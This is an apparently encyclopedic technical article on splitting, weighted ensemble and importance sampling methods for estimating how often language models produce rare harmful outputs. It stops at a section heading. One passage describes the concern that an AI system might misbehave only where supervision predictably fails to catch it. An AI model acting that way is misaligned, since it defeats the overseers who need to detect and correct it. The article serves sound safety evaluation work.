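# Multi-level splitting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo for sampling rare undesirable outputs of language models

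## Why ordinary sampling cannot measure very rare outputs

Multi-level splitting and twisted sequential Monte Carlo are two families of random-sampling algorithms that researchers use to find outputs a language model produces very rarely, and to estimate how rarely. Both concentrate computation on the partly written responses most likely to end in the behaviour of interest, and both track probabilities so that the user can recover the behaviour's frequency under the original model. Researchers use them because the obvious alternative, sampling the model many times and counting, takes a lot of computation when the behaviour is very rare.

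A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the next token is a random draw from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$$

For a fixed prompt, the base model (the unmodified model under study) defines a probability distribution $p$ over responses $y$. The probability $p(y)$ of any given response can be calculated from the token probabilities. Let the event $S$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour, as judged by a fixed rule, a classifier or a judge model (a second language model that grades the first). Its probability is $p(S) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y)$. This sum is hard to compute when $S$ is large, and with a vocabulary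 of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ possible responses of just fifty tokens.

Some methods need a numerical score for each response, not just a yes or no. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) count a response as part of the event when its score reaches a threshold. A score helps a lot in a search because it identifies near misses, but it assumes that the behaviour comes in degrees. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) object in *PosteriorBench* that most behaviours people worry about have no natural halfway point. For example, an agent either tries to hack a website or does not.

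### The cost of counting

Direct sampling draws $n$ responses from the base model and reports the fraction that fall in the event. Each draw counts as 1 with probability $p(S)$ and as 0 otherwise, so a single draw has variance $p(S)(1-p(S))$ and the average of $n$ draws has that variance divided by $n$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p(S)$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p(S)}{n\,p(S)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(S)}}$$

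The expected number of hits, or samples that land in the event, is $n\,p(S)$. For rare events, the relative error depends only on this number. A hundred hits give an error of about ten per cent, whether they took a hundred thousand draws or a hundred billion. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, writes this rule as $n \approx 100/p(S)$ and gives the example of an event with probability $10^{-9}$, which takes $10^{11}$ draws.

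Estimating a behaviour's probability with ten per cent error when $p(S) = 10^{-6}$ takes about $10^8$ responses, all of which the evaluator must generate and grade. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University page on an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. If an average of one message in a million drew the behaviour, it would appear about 2,500 times a day. The $10^8$ responses needed to measure this one behaviour once equal roughly an hour of ChatGPT's entire traffic.

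With a smaller budget, most runs contain no hits. If $p(S) = 10^{-6}$ and each run has 10,000 draws, about 99 runs in 100 return an estimate of zero. The remaining run contains one hit and returns $10^{-4}$, which is a hundred times too high. The estimator is *unbiased*, which means only that its estimates are correct on average over many runs, and no single run is useful. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a probability of $10^{-10}$ cannot be distinguished from one of $10^{-20}$ when both give estimates of zero. Auditors may miss a real failure if the estimate is too low, or investigate a false alarm if it is too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, argue that the choice of estimator should depend on which error is worse for the application.

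Small samples can mislead in ordinary safety tests too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. They first generated one response per request by taking the most probable token at each step, then drew 10,000 random responses per request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully in the first test and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent in the second. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. A judge model graded all these responses, and its mistakes begin to matter with this many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 will produce, on average, one false hit per request. All of these methods measure the probability of the event as the grader defines it.

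### Rare responses and rare prompts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists this measurement problem among its research priorities. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* adopts Wu and Hilton's formulation: given a model and a formally specified distribution of inputs, estimate the probability that the output has some property, "even when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling". AISI is concerned about AI systems that intend to subvert human supervision. Such a system might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail to catch it, and a benchmark of a few hundred questions would probably not include one. Wu and Hilton add that a shift in the inputs after release, accidental or caused by an attacker, can make a rare failure common.

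The probability being estimated depends heavily on the input distribution. If the specified distribution gives no probability to the situations in which the system would misbehave, the true probability of misbehavior is zero, and even a perfect estimator will return zero. Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in deployment, and defining the catastrophe so strictly that the model could not trigger it by accident.

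Sampling one reply to each of many random prompts also cannot show whether the risk is spread across all prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose every prompt to one service has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply, while in another service one prompt in a million always draws one and the rest never do. Each sampled reply is equally likely to be harmful in both services, but the remedies differ. In the first, a persistent user can get a harmful reply by repeating any prompt, and there is no particular prompt to block. In the second, repeating an ordinary prompt a billion times produces no harmful reply, but anyone who finds a bad prompt can reproduce the failure at will.

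*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures for prompts that routinely produce a behaviour and for rare failures that add up over many prompts. Both measures use a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one random reply to it shows the behaviour. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when each of $n$ prompts gets a single reply, or $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. If a million prompts each have an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent, but the behaviour frequency is zero at any threshold of $10^{-6}$ or higher.

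Wu and Hilton studied rare prompts. Their models always output the most probable token, so only the prompt is random. Angell and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Xun and colleagues all fix the prompt and study the random response, and $p(S)$ below also assumes a fixed prompt unless the text says otherwise. An estimate for one prompt is poor evidence about similar prompts, because Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The same mathematics applies when the prompt is random too. As Xun and colleagues note, a second model can write the prompt in the user's place, and $p$ then describes the prompt and the reply together.

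### Estimating a frequency and collecting examples

A developer who has learned that a behaviour occurs once in a million responses will want to see it. That calls for samples from the behaviour posterior, the base model's distribution restricted to the event:

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S]}{p(S)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y \in S]$ equals 1 for responses in the event and 0 for all others. The conditional distribution keeps the relative frequencies that hits have in normal use, so a sample from it shows what the behaviour usually looks like. The simplest way to get one is rejection sampling, which draws from the base model until it produces a hit. The sample is exact, and each one takes $1/p(S)$ draws on average.

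Estimating $p(S)$ and sampling from $p_S$ are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A jailbreak prompt may produce thousands of hits without showing how often the behaviour occurs without the jailbreak, or whether it looks the same when it does. Conversely, Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that leads to a particular output is computationally infeasible, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as a random function.

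### Importance sampling

The standard way to make hits more common without losing track of their frequency is importance sampling. It draws responses from some other distribution $q$, the proposal, under which the behaviour is less rare. Each response then gets an importance weight, its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the proposal, and the estimate is the weighted share of hits:

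$$w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \hat{p}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in S]$$

If the proposal makes a response a thousand times more likely than the base model does, that response gets a weight of 1/1000. The average of one term over the proposal is $\sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \in S] = \sum_{y \in S} p(y) = p(S)$. The factor $q(y)$ cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any $q$ that gives positive probability to every response in $S$ that the base model can produce.

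The best proposal is the behaviour posterior. Substituting $q = p_S$ makes every weight equal to $p(S)$, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing down $p_S$ requires already knowing $p(S)$. But the two tasks are connected, because the closer a sampler comes to producing typical examples, the better it serves as a proposal, provided that its probabilities $q(y)$ are computable.

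Unbiasedness is cheap and says nothing about the spread of the weights. For a language model the weight is a product over tokens, and small differences compound. A response of 200 tokens, each five per cent more likely under the base model than under the proposal, has a weight of about 17,000. A few such responses can swamp all the rest. The usual summary of the damage is the effective sample size,

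$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 as a single weight takes over. Owen illustrates it with a software project of ten tasks, each of random length, and asks for the probability that the whole takes more than 70 days when the average is about 18. Direct sampling gave two hits in 10,000. A first proposal, which made all ten tasks four times as long on average, left an effective sample size of 4.9 out of 10,000, with 43 per cent of the weight on one draw. A second stretched only the four tasks on the project's critical path (those whose delay holds up everything else). With 200,000 draws it reached an effective sample size of about 7,470 and put the probability at $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, with a standard error near one per cent. Direct sampling would have needed some 230 million draws to collect that many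 hits.

A high effective sample size does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the formula never gives a value below 1, even for an estimator with infinite variance, and that it depends only on the weights, so it ignores how varied the samples are. If an algorithm copies one sample $n$ times and gives the copies equal weights, the formula returns $n$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the estimated variance can also be misleadingly small well before the estimate is accurate, because the responses that would carry the large weights have not been sampled yet.

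Owen gives an example of this kind of failure. The event is that at least one of two independent standard normal variables exceeds 6. An adaptive method shifted its proposal towards large values of one variable, rarely or never sampled cases where the other exceeded 6, and reported about half the true probability.

### Coverage, realism and sample size

Two numbers separate the ways in which a sampler's hits can differ from the real ones. Write $q_S$ for the proposal restricted to the event, and $q(S)$ for its hit rate, the fraction of its outputs that are hits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $a$ and $b$ is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with $a$ supplying the average:

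$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_y a(y)\,\log \frac{a(y)}{b(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b)$ is zero when the distributions $a$ and $b$ agree, and otherwise its value generally changes if they are swapped. Xun and colleagues measure coverage by the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S)$, which averages over real hits, and realism by the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q_S \,\|\, p_S)$, which averages over the sampler's hits. Suppose a sampler reproduces one half of the posterior perfectly and never produces the other half. Its forward divergence is infinite, but its reverse divergence is only $\log 2$, about 0.7, because all its outputs are realistic. If instead half of a sampler's hits are faithful and half are gibberish that happens to contain the forbidden word, its forward divergence is at most $\log 2$ and its reverse divergence is very large.

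For estimating $p(S)$, coverage is the one that counts. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, when the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean, the number of draws needed to get the ratio $\hat{p}(S)/p(S)$ close to 1 is roughly $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q))$, and that substantially fewer will probably fail. Because $q(y) = q(S)\,q_S(y)$ for every hit, this number splits into two factors:

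$$\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q)\big) = \frac{1}{q(S)} \, \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, q_S)\big)$$

The first factor is the expected number of samples per hit, and the second is the multiplier for poor coverage. If the proposal is the base model itself, the second factor is 1 and the formula gives $1/p(S)$, the number of samples direct sampling needs. A forward divergence of 3 multiplies the number of samples needed by about 20, and a divergence of 10 by about 22,000, so a proposal that hits every time can still need more samples than direct sampling.

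The rule is good only for orders of magnitude. Owen calculated that one of the theorems, if read literally as a guarantee of 95 per cent confidence, requires more than $6.55 \times 10^{12}$ times the exponential. But the rule still works where variance fails as a guide. For example, *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case in which the estimator's mean squared error is infinite, but the divergence is finite and the threshold still applies.

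### The value of a prefix

Importance sampling as described so far weighs complete responses. A language model, however, writes its responses in order, and the odds of a hit change as it writes. For a prefix $y_{1:t}$, the first $t$ tokens of a response, the prefix value is the probability that the base model, continuing from there, ends in the event:

$$V(y_{1:t}) = \Pr_{p}\left(y \in S \mid y_{1:t}\right)$$

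Before the first token, $V$ equals $p(S)$, and once the response is complete, it is 1 or 0. In between, it may change by orders of magnitude within a few words, for instance when the model starts to comply with a harmful request instead of refusing it. Calculating $V$ exactly is as hard as calculating $p(S)$, because it is the same problem with a longer prompt. An approximation is enough for an algorithm to choose which unfinished responses should get more computation.

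## How splitting reaches a rare event in stages

Splitting runs many random processes side by side, drops the ones that have made little progress towards the event, and replaces them with copies of the more advanced ones. Each copy then continues independently. Since the algorithm records what fraction survives each round, the user can estimate how often the event would have happened without any copying.

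Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 and credited the idea to von Neumann. They applied it to nuclear shielding, where a barrier stops nearly every particle. A particle halfway through has a far better chance of getting through than one that has just entered, so the method splits it into several copies there and follows each one. Researchers have rediscovered splitting many times since, according to *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021). It appeared in 1994 as RESTART, for estimating how often a telecommunications network loses packets, and in 1997 as PERM, for simulating polymer chains. Users of these early versions had to fix the stages in advance. Subset simulation, developed for engineering (Au and Beck, 2001), and adaptive multilevel splitting (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) choose the stages during the run.

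Splitting also leaves the process unchanged, an advantage that Bréhier (2015) stresses in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*. Unlike importance sampling, it needs no proposal distribution, because it only sets how often to continue from each intermediate state.

### A product of larger probabilities

To define the stages, give every response $y$ a score $h(y)$ and choose levels $a_1 < a_2 < \dots < a_m$ so that a response belongs to the event exactly when its score reaches $a_m$. Let $S_i$ be the set of responses that score at least $a_i$. Each set lies inside the one before it, and $S_m = S$, so $p(S_i \mid S_{i-1}) = p(S_i)/p(S_{i-1})$. When these ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except $p(S)$:

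$$p(S) = p(S_1)\,\prod_{i=2}^{m} p(S_i \mid S_{i-1})$$

A probability of $10^{-6}$ is the product of six factors of 0.1, and a thousand independent draws are enough to estimate each factor with a relative error of about nine per cent. Getting those draws is the hard part. To estimate $p(S_2 \mid S_1)$, the algorithm needs responses that have already reached the first level, in the proportions in which the base model would produce them. It gets them by reusing the survivors of the previous stage.

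### The algorithm

When a process unfolds in steps, such as a particle crossing a shield or a model writing a response token by token, the score also applies to intermediate states. A path reaches a level when any state along it scores high enough. With $N$ particles, the algorithm goes as follows.

1. Start all $N$ particles from the same initial state.
2. Set the next level, either from a list made in advance or from the particles' own scores.
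3. Run each particle until it reaches the level or ends without reaching it.
4. Drop the particles that failed, and record the fraction that survived.
5. Draw $N$ times from the survivors, with replacement, to restore the population.
6. Continue each copy from the point where its parent reached the level, with fresh random numbers.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the level is the event itself, then multiply the recorded fractions.

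If $N_i$ particles survive level $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(S) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{N_i}{N}.$$

If nothing survives some level, the estimate is zero.

Another version gives each survivor of level $i$ a fixed number of copies, $R_i$, and lets the population vary. Its estimate is the number of particles that reach the event, divided by $N R_1 R_2 \cdots R_{m-1}$. If one particle in ten survives each level, ten copies keep the population steady, five copies halve it at every level until it dies out, and twenty copies double it. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, show that for a given budget, it is best to choose $R_i$ so that $R_i$ times the survival probability equals 1. Drawing a fixed total of $N$ from the survivors achieves this balance without tuning.

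Copying does not bias the result, as the value $V$ from the previous section helps to explain. The product of the fractions recorded so far and the average value of the current particles has the same expectation throughout the run. It begins at $p(S)$. Running the particles onward leaves their average value unchanged in expectation, because $V$ is itself an average over possible continuations. Every failed particle has value zero, so dropping the failures raises the average by a factor of $N/N_i$, and multiplying by the recorded fraction $N_i/N$ cancels the rise. Random copying also leaves the average unchanged in expectation. At the end, the surviving particles are all in the event and have value 1, so the product of the fractions alone has expectation $p(S)$.

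This argument holds even if the score is poor and $N$ is small, as long as every path into the event passes every level first. It leaves out the dependence between copies of one parent, which affects the spread of the estimates but not their mean.

### Fixed and adaptive levels

Levels fixed in advance can easily be badly placed. If each particle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing some level, about 37 per cent of runs with a thousand particles lose all of them there and return an estimate of zero. For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when the survival probability is the same at every level, but placing the levels that way requires knowing the probabilities that the run is meant to estimate.

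Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its levels from the particles' scores. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) gives a complete version for step-by-step processes. The user chooses the number of particles $n$ and a minimum number $k$ to drop per round. Every particle first runs to its end, and the algorithm records the highest score along its path. The $k$-th lowest of these peaks becomes the level. The algorithm drops every particle whose peak is at or below the level. It replaces each one by copying a randomly chosen survivor's path up to the first state that scores strictly above the level, then regenerating the rest. If it drops $K$ particles, it multiplies its running estimate of the event's probability by $(n-K)/n$. The rounds stop once the level passes a preset maximum, and the algorithm then multiplies the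 estimate by the fraction of particles that are in the event.

The number of particles dropped, $K$, can exceed $k$ because of ties. Suppose five particles have peaks of 2, 3, 3, 5 and 8, and $k = 2$. The level is 3, and three particles are at or below it, so the correct factor is 2/5. A programmer might reasonably drop exactly two particles and multiply by 3/5, but the leftover particle then takes up a place in a later round, so the run needs more rounds and the estimate comes out too low. Bréhier and colleagues tested this on a drifting random walk with a true probability of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$. Dropping exactly $k$ particles gave an average estimate of $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ over six million runs, nearly a hundred times too low. Another version, which also copied paths from states exactly at the level, averaged about half the true value. Ties are unusual when scores are continuous, but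 a judge model that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 would produce them constantly.

Bréhier and colleagues proved that, if ties are handled correctly, the estimate is unbiased for any score, any number of particles and any $k$. The proof also requires that the run end after finitely many rounds and that the choice of each level depend only on what the paths did up to that level. The guarantee would be lost if a level were set using how the surviving paths finished.

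Splitting is harder to apply to whole objects with no order in time, because a copy has no earlier point to continue from. Subset simulation instead changes each copy slightly, using Markov chain moves that preserve the base distribution restricted to the region above the current level. The estimate is still unbiased if the levels are fixed, by the general theory of sequential Monte Carlo, which includes splitting as a special case. For adaptive levels, Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove the weaker result that the estimate converges to the true probability as the number of particles grows, with normally distributed errors in the limit. This result does not bound the error of a run with a few hundred particles.

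| Levels | How copies become new samples | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Continue from where the parent reached the level | Unbiased for any number of particles | Hodgson and colleagues, citing Amrein and Künsch |
| Adaptive | Fresh independent draws from above the level, with a continuous score (an idealisation) | Unbiased for any $n$ and $k$ | Bréhier |
| Adaptive | Continue from the parent's first state above the level, with ties handled correctly | Unbiased for any score, $n$ and $k$ | Bréhier and colleagues |
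| Adaptive | Markov chain moves | Correct in the limit of many particles | Cérou and Guyader |

The unbiasedness results apply to the estimates of $p(S)$ and of the probability of any narrower event inside $S$, such as the model producing a forbidden answer in French. The share of forbidden answers that are in French is estimated by the ratio of these two estimates, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. So a developer who uses the final particles as examples from the behaviour posterior has a weaker guarantee than one who only wants to estimate $p(S)$.

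### The error in an idealised run

Suppose $p(S) = 10^{-6}$ and six levels divide it into equal survival probabilities of 0.1. At each level the algorithm makes 1,000 independent draws from the base distribution above the previous level. The surviving fraction at one level has relative variance $0.9/(0.1 \times 1000) = 0.009$. For independent factors with small errors, the relative variances approximately add:

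$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}(S))}{p(S)^2} \approx 6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000} = 0.054$$

With 6,000 draws, splitting has a relative error of $\sqrt{0.054}$, or about 23 per cent. Direct sampling needs $1/(0.054 \times 10^{-6})$ draws, or about 18 million, for the same error.

Splitting's advantage over direct sampling grows as the event gets rarer. An event with probability $10^{-12}$ takes twelve such levels, and keeping the error at 23 per cent takes 2,000 draws at each level, or 24,000 in total. That is four times as many draws as for an event with probability $10^{-6}$, whereas direct sampling would need a million times as many.

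Once there are enough levels, their exact number matters less. With the same 6,000 draws spread evenly over the levels, the error is about 82 per cent with two levels, 39 per cent with three, 23 per cent with six and 22 per cent with nine. It starts to rise again with twelve, because each level has too few draws. Lagnoux and Lezaud similarly find that, if every restarted particle takes the same amount of computation, adding a level within a single gap does not help when at least one particle in nine already crosses that gap.

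The adaptive algorithm does slightly better because it redraws only the particles it drops. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the relative variance of its estimate approaches $-\log p(S)/n$ for large $n$, for any fixed number $k$ of particles dropped per round. A run makes about $-n \log p(S)$ new draws in addition to the original $n$. For a one-in-a-million event, a run with 256 particles makes about 3,800 draws in total and matches the 23 per cent error of the six-level run.

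All these figures assume independent draws at every level, but in real runs the particles at each stage are copies of earlier ones and may share most of their history. In one run plotted in Bréhier and colleagues' paper on unbiasedness, all 20 final particles descended from two of the originals. In Cérou and Guyader's formula, the limiting variance is at least the idealised value, and the extra terms disappear if every new particle is independent of its parent. So 23 per cent is the best that the six-level run can be expected to do, and how much worse it does depends mainly on the score.

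### The ideal score

The best score for a state is the probability of reaching the event from there. Probabilists call this function the committor, and for a language model it is the prefix value $V$. If the score is $V$, all particles that stop exactly at a level have the same chance of success, so it doesn't matter which of them the algorithm copies.

Lagnoux and Lezaud make this precise for the version with fixed levels and a fixed number of copies. Let $A_k$ be the expected number of particles that arrive at level $k$ and $C_k$ the expected number of copies that set out from it, with $C_0 = N$. Let $q_k$ be the probability of reaching level $k$ from the level before. Finally, let $c_k^2$ be the variance of $V$ among the arriving particles, divided by the square of its mean. Their result, in this notation, is

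$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}(S))}{p(S)^2} = \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{1}{C_k}\,\frac{1-q_{k+1}}{q_{k+1}} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(\frac{1}{A_k}-\frac{1}{C_k}\right)c_k^2 .$$

The terms in $q$ depend on the number and spacing of the levels. With $C_k = 1000$ and $q_k = 0.1$ at six levels, they add up to 0.054, as in the idealised run. The terms in $c_k^2$ are the penalty for an imperfect score, and they vanish when every particle arriving at a level has the same value. With an ideal score, copying therefore adds no penalty, and the six-level figure holds even though the particles share ancestors. Extra copies cannot remove the penalty for a bad score. As $C_k$ grows, the terms in $q$ after the first stage shrink towards zero, but the penalty at level $k$ rises towards $c_k^2/A_k$.

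Lagnoux and Lezaud give an example of a badly chosen level. Half of all particles reach it in a region where the chance of going on to the event is 0.001, and another 1% reach it in a region where the chance is 0.1. The event has probability 0.0015, and two thirds of that comes from the second group. Both groups have the same score, so nearly all the algorithm's copies are of particles from the first group, which will probably fail to reach the event.

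If a run starts with 1,000 particles and every survivor gets ten copies, it simulates about 6,100 path segments, and the formula gives a relative error of 33 per cent. Direct sampling with 6,100 complete paths has the same error, so splitting gains little beyond shorter paths. Suppose instead that every state on the level has the same value, and that the level is placed so that 3.9 per cent of particles reach it and 3.9 per cent of those continue to the event. With 3,050 particles at each of the two stages, the error falls to 13 per cent.

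A poor score can also make the typical run misleading. In the paper on unbiasedness, Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle moving at random over a landscape with two valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. They estimated the probability, about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, that the particle reaches the far valley before falling back into the near one. They did six million runs with each score, using 100 particles per run. The estimates averaged $6.2 \times 10^{-11}$ with distance from the starting valley as the score and $6.5 \times 10^{-11}$ with horizontal position, in good agreement, as expected of an unbiased method. Leaving out the highest 1,000 of the six million estimates lowered the average to $4.8 \times 10^{-11}$ for distance and $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$ for horizontal position.

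The upper channel accounts for about three quarters of the true probability. Ranking particles by horizontal position favours those in the lower channel at the early levels, so the algorithm usually discards those in the upper channel before their better chance of reaching the far valley becomes apparent. Among the runs that reached the far valley, only about four in 10,000 did so through the upper channel alone, and their estimates averaged about two thousand times the true probability. Even a hundred runs would almost certainly include none of these and give an estimate several times too low.

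Since $V$ is as hard to calculate as $p(S)$, a practical score can only approximate $V$. The score should rank states in roughly the same order as $V$, and in particular it should not favour one route to the event at early levels and another later. Because the expected estimate is the same for every score, Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. In a version of the two-channel problem with an even rarer event, the intervals still did not overlap after six million runs.

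## Splitting partial responses as the model writes them

Splitting suits language models because they write in order and choose each token at random. Copies of the same prefix soon diverge without Markov chain moves, and every token comes from the base model. The algorithm doesn't need the token probabilities, only the ability to stop the model, copy the text and resume. Copying achieves nothing if the model always outputs the most probable token, and little over stretches where each token is nearly certain, because the copies continue in the same way.

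Liu and colleagues use a form of splitting called a weighted ensemble, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Multi-level splitting drops every particle that misses a level, whereas a weighted ensemble sorts the particles into bins and keeps at least one in every occupied bin. Unpromising prefixes can survive, but in fewer copies, each representing more probability. This is useful for text because a response that looks harmless at its tenth token may be harmful by its fiftieth.

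### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of particles $N$ and a series of checkpoints, for example every 16 tokens. Each particle starts as an empty response with weight $1/N$.

1. Extend every prefix to the next checkpoint with tokens from the base model, leaving its weight unchanged.
2. Sort the prefixes into bins, so that those in one bin seem to have similar chances of ending in the event. Add up the weights in each bin $b$ to get its total, $W_b$.
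3. Decide how many particles $n_b$ each bin will have next. Every occupied bin gets at least one, and the numbers add up to $N$.
4. Within each bin, draw $n_b$ times with replacement, choosing each prefix with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Give each particle drawn from bin $b$ the weight $W_b/n_b$, so that the bin's total weight stays the same.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the responses are complete. There is no resampling after the last stretch. The estimate of $p(S)$ is the total weight of the responses that fall in the event.

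Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number of particles. To do this, they discard most of the openings in a bin that has thousands of ordinary ones and make many copies of those in a bin that has only three unusual ones.

For example, suppose four prefixes, A to D, have reached the last checkpoint, each with weight 1/4. Their prefix values, which the algorithm does not know, are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.40. The binning rule puts A, B and C in one bin and D in another, and each bin gets two particles.

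| Bin | Prefixes and their values | Total weight | Particles after resampling | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A (0), B (0.02), C (0.04) | 3/4 | Two random draws from A, B and C | 3/8 |
| Promising | D (0.40) | 1/4 | Two copies of D | 1/8 |

Suppose the ordinary bin yields A and C. The model then finishes one response from A, one from C and two from D. If one copy of D ends in the event and no other response does, the estimate is 1/8. If the response from C also ends in the event, the estimate is 1/8 + 3/8, or 1/2.

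Before resampling, the four prefixes together represent a probability of 0.115, the sum of each prefix's weight times its value. Drawing A twice would lower this to 0.10 and drawing C twice would raise it to 0.13, but the average over all possible draws is still 0.115.

### Why any binning rule gives an unbiased estimate

In general, the algorithm draws a prefix with weight $w_i$ in bin $b$ an average of $n_b w_i/W_b$ times, and each copy weighs $W_b/n_b$. The copies therefore have an expected total weight of $w_i$, regardless of the bins and $n_b$. Extending the prefixes also leaves their weighted average value unchanged in expectation, for the same reason as in multi-level splitting. That average starts at $p(S)$, and at the end it equals the total weight of the hits.

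Liu and colleagues conclude that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any number of particles. The choice of bins and $n_b$ may depend on anything that has happened up to the current checkpoint, but not on what happens later. So the user can compute new bins from the current prefixes at every checkpoint, or change the binning rule halfway through a response. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) had already proved the general result in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact*, for bins that change during the run and for processes whose next step depends on their whole history. *Analysis and optimization of weighted ensemble sampling* (2016) extended the proof to a version of the method that needs no bins.

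Liu and colleagues also prove that the error shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, but their bound is too loose to be much use for rare events. If the model writes in $K$ stretches and every occupied bin holds at least a fraction $a$ of the particles, the variance is at most $K/(2aN)$. For five stretches, twelve equally filled bins and 14,336 particles, the bound allows a standard error of about 0.05, which is about 5,000 times as large as a probability of $10^{-5}$. The actual error depends on how well the bins sort the prefixes.

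### What makes the estimate vary

For a prefix $i$ at a checkpoint, let $u_i$ be the variance of its value at the next checkpoint, over the random tokens in between. For a bin $b$, let $s_b^2$ be the weighted variance of the values of the prefixes in it just before resampling. Liu and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}(S)) = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{stretches}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i^2\,u_i\Big]}_{\text{extension}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{resamplings}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_b \frac{W_b^2}{n_b}\,s_b^2\Big]}_{\text{resampling}}$$

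*Optimizing weighted ensemble sampling of steady states* (2018) calls these two parts mutation variance and selection variance.

The extension part is larger when prefixes whose outcome is still uncertain have heavy weights. The weights are squared, so replacing one prefix with two copies of half the weight halves its contribution. The resampling part is larger when a bin mixes prefixes of high and low value, especially if the bin has a large weight and few particles. A bin whose prefixes all have the same value adds nothing to it.

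In the four-prefix example, finishing A, B, C and D without resampling gives an estimate with a variance of 0.0186. Resampling with D in its own bin reduces the variance to 0.0130, almost all of which comes from the extension part. If a poor binning rule instead puts D with A and B and leaves C by itself, D may not be drawn, and if it is, each copy has a weight of 3/8. The estimate is still unbiased, but its variance rises to 0.0351, nearly twice the variance without resampling.

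For large $N$, Liu and colleagues find that the best number of particles in a bin, $n_b$, is proportional to the bin's probability times the standard deviation of its prefixes' values at the next checkpoint. Nobody can calculate this exactly because the prefix values are unknown. In molecular simulation, *Reducing Weighted Ensemble Variance With Optimal Trajectory Management* (2025) estimates a similar quantity from a preliminary run, then sets the bin boundaries so that the quantity is about the same in every bin. Equal numbers of particles per bin are then close to the best choice. Liu and colleagues also use equal numbers, but they don't set their bin boundaries this way.

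As a result, adding bins can make their method worse. With equal numbers of particles per bin, doubling the number of bins helps only if it more than halves the sum, over the bins, of squared probability times the variance of the next values. Suppose a user splits a single bin into two, with 99 per cent of the probability in one and one per cent in the other, and the next values vary as much within each new bin as they did in the original. Half the particles now go to the bin with one per cent of the probability, and the checkpoint's contribution to the variance nearly doubles.

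### When it beats direct sampling

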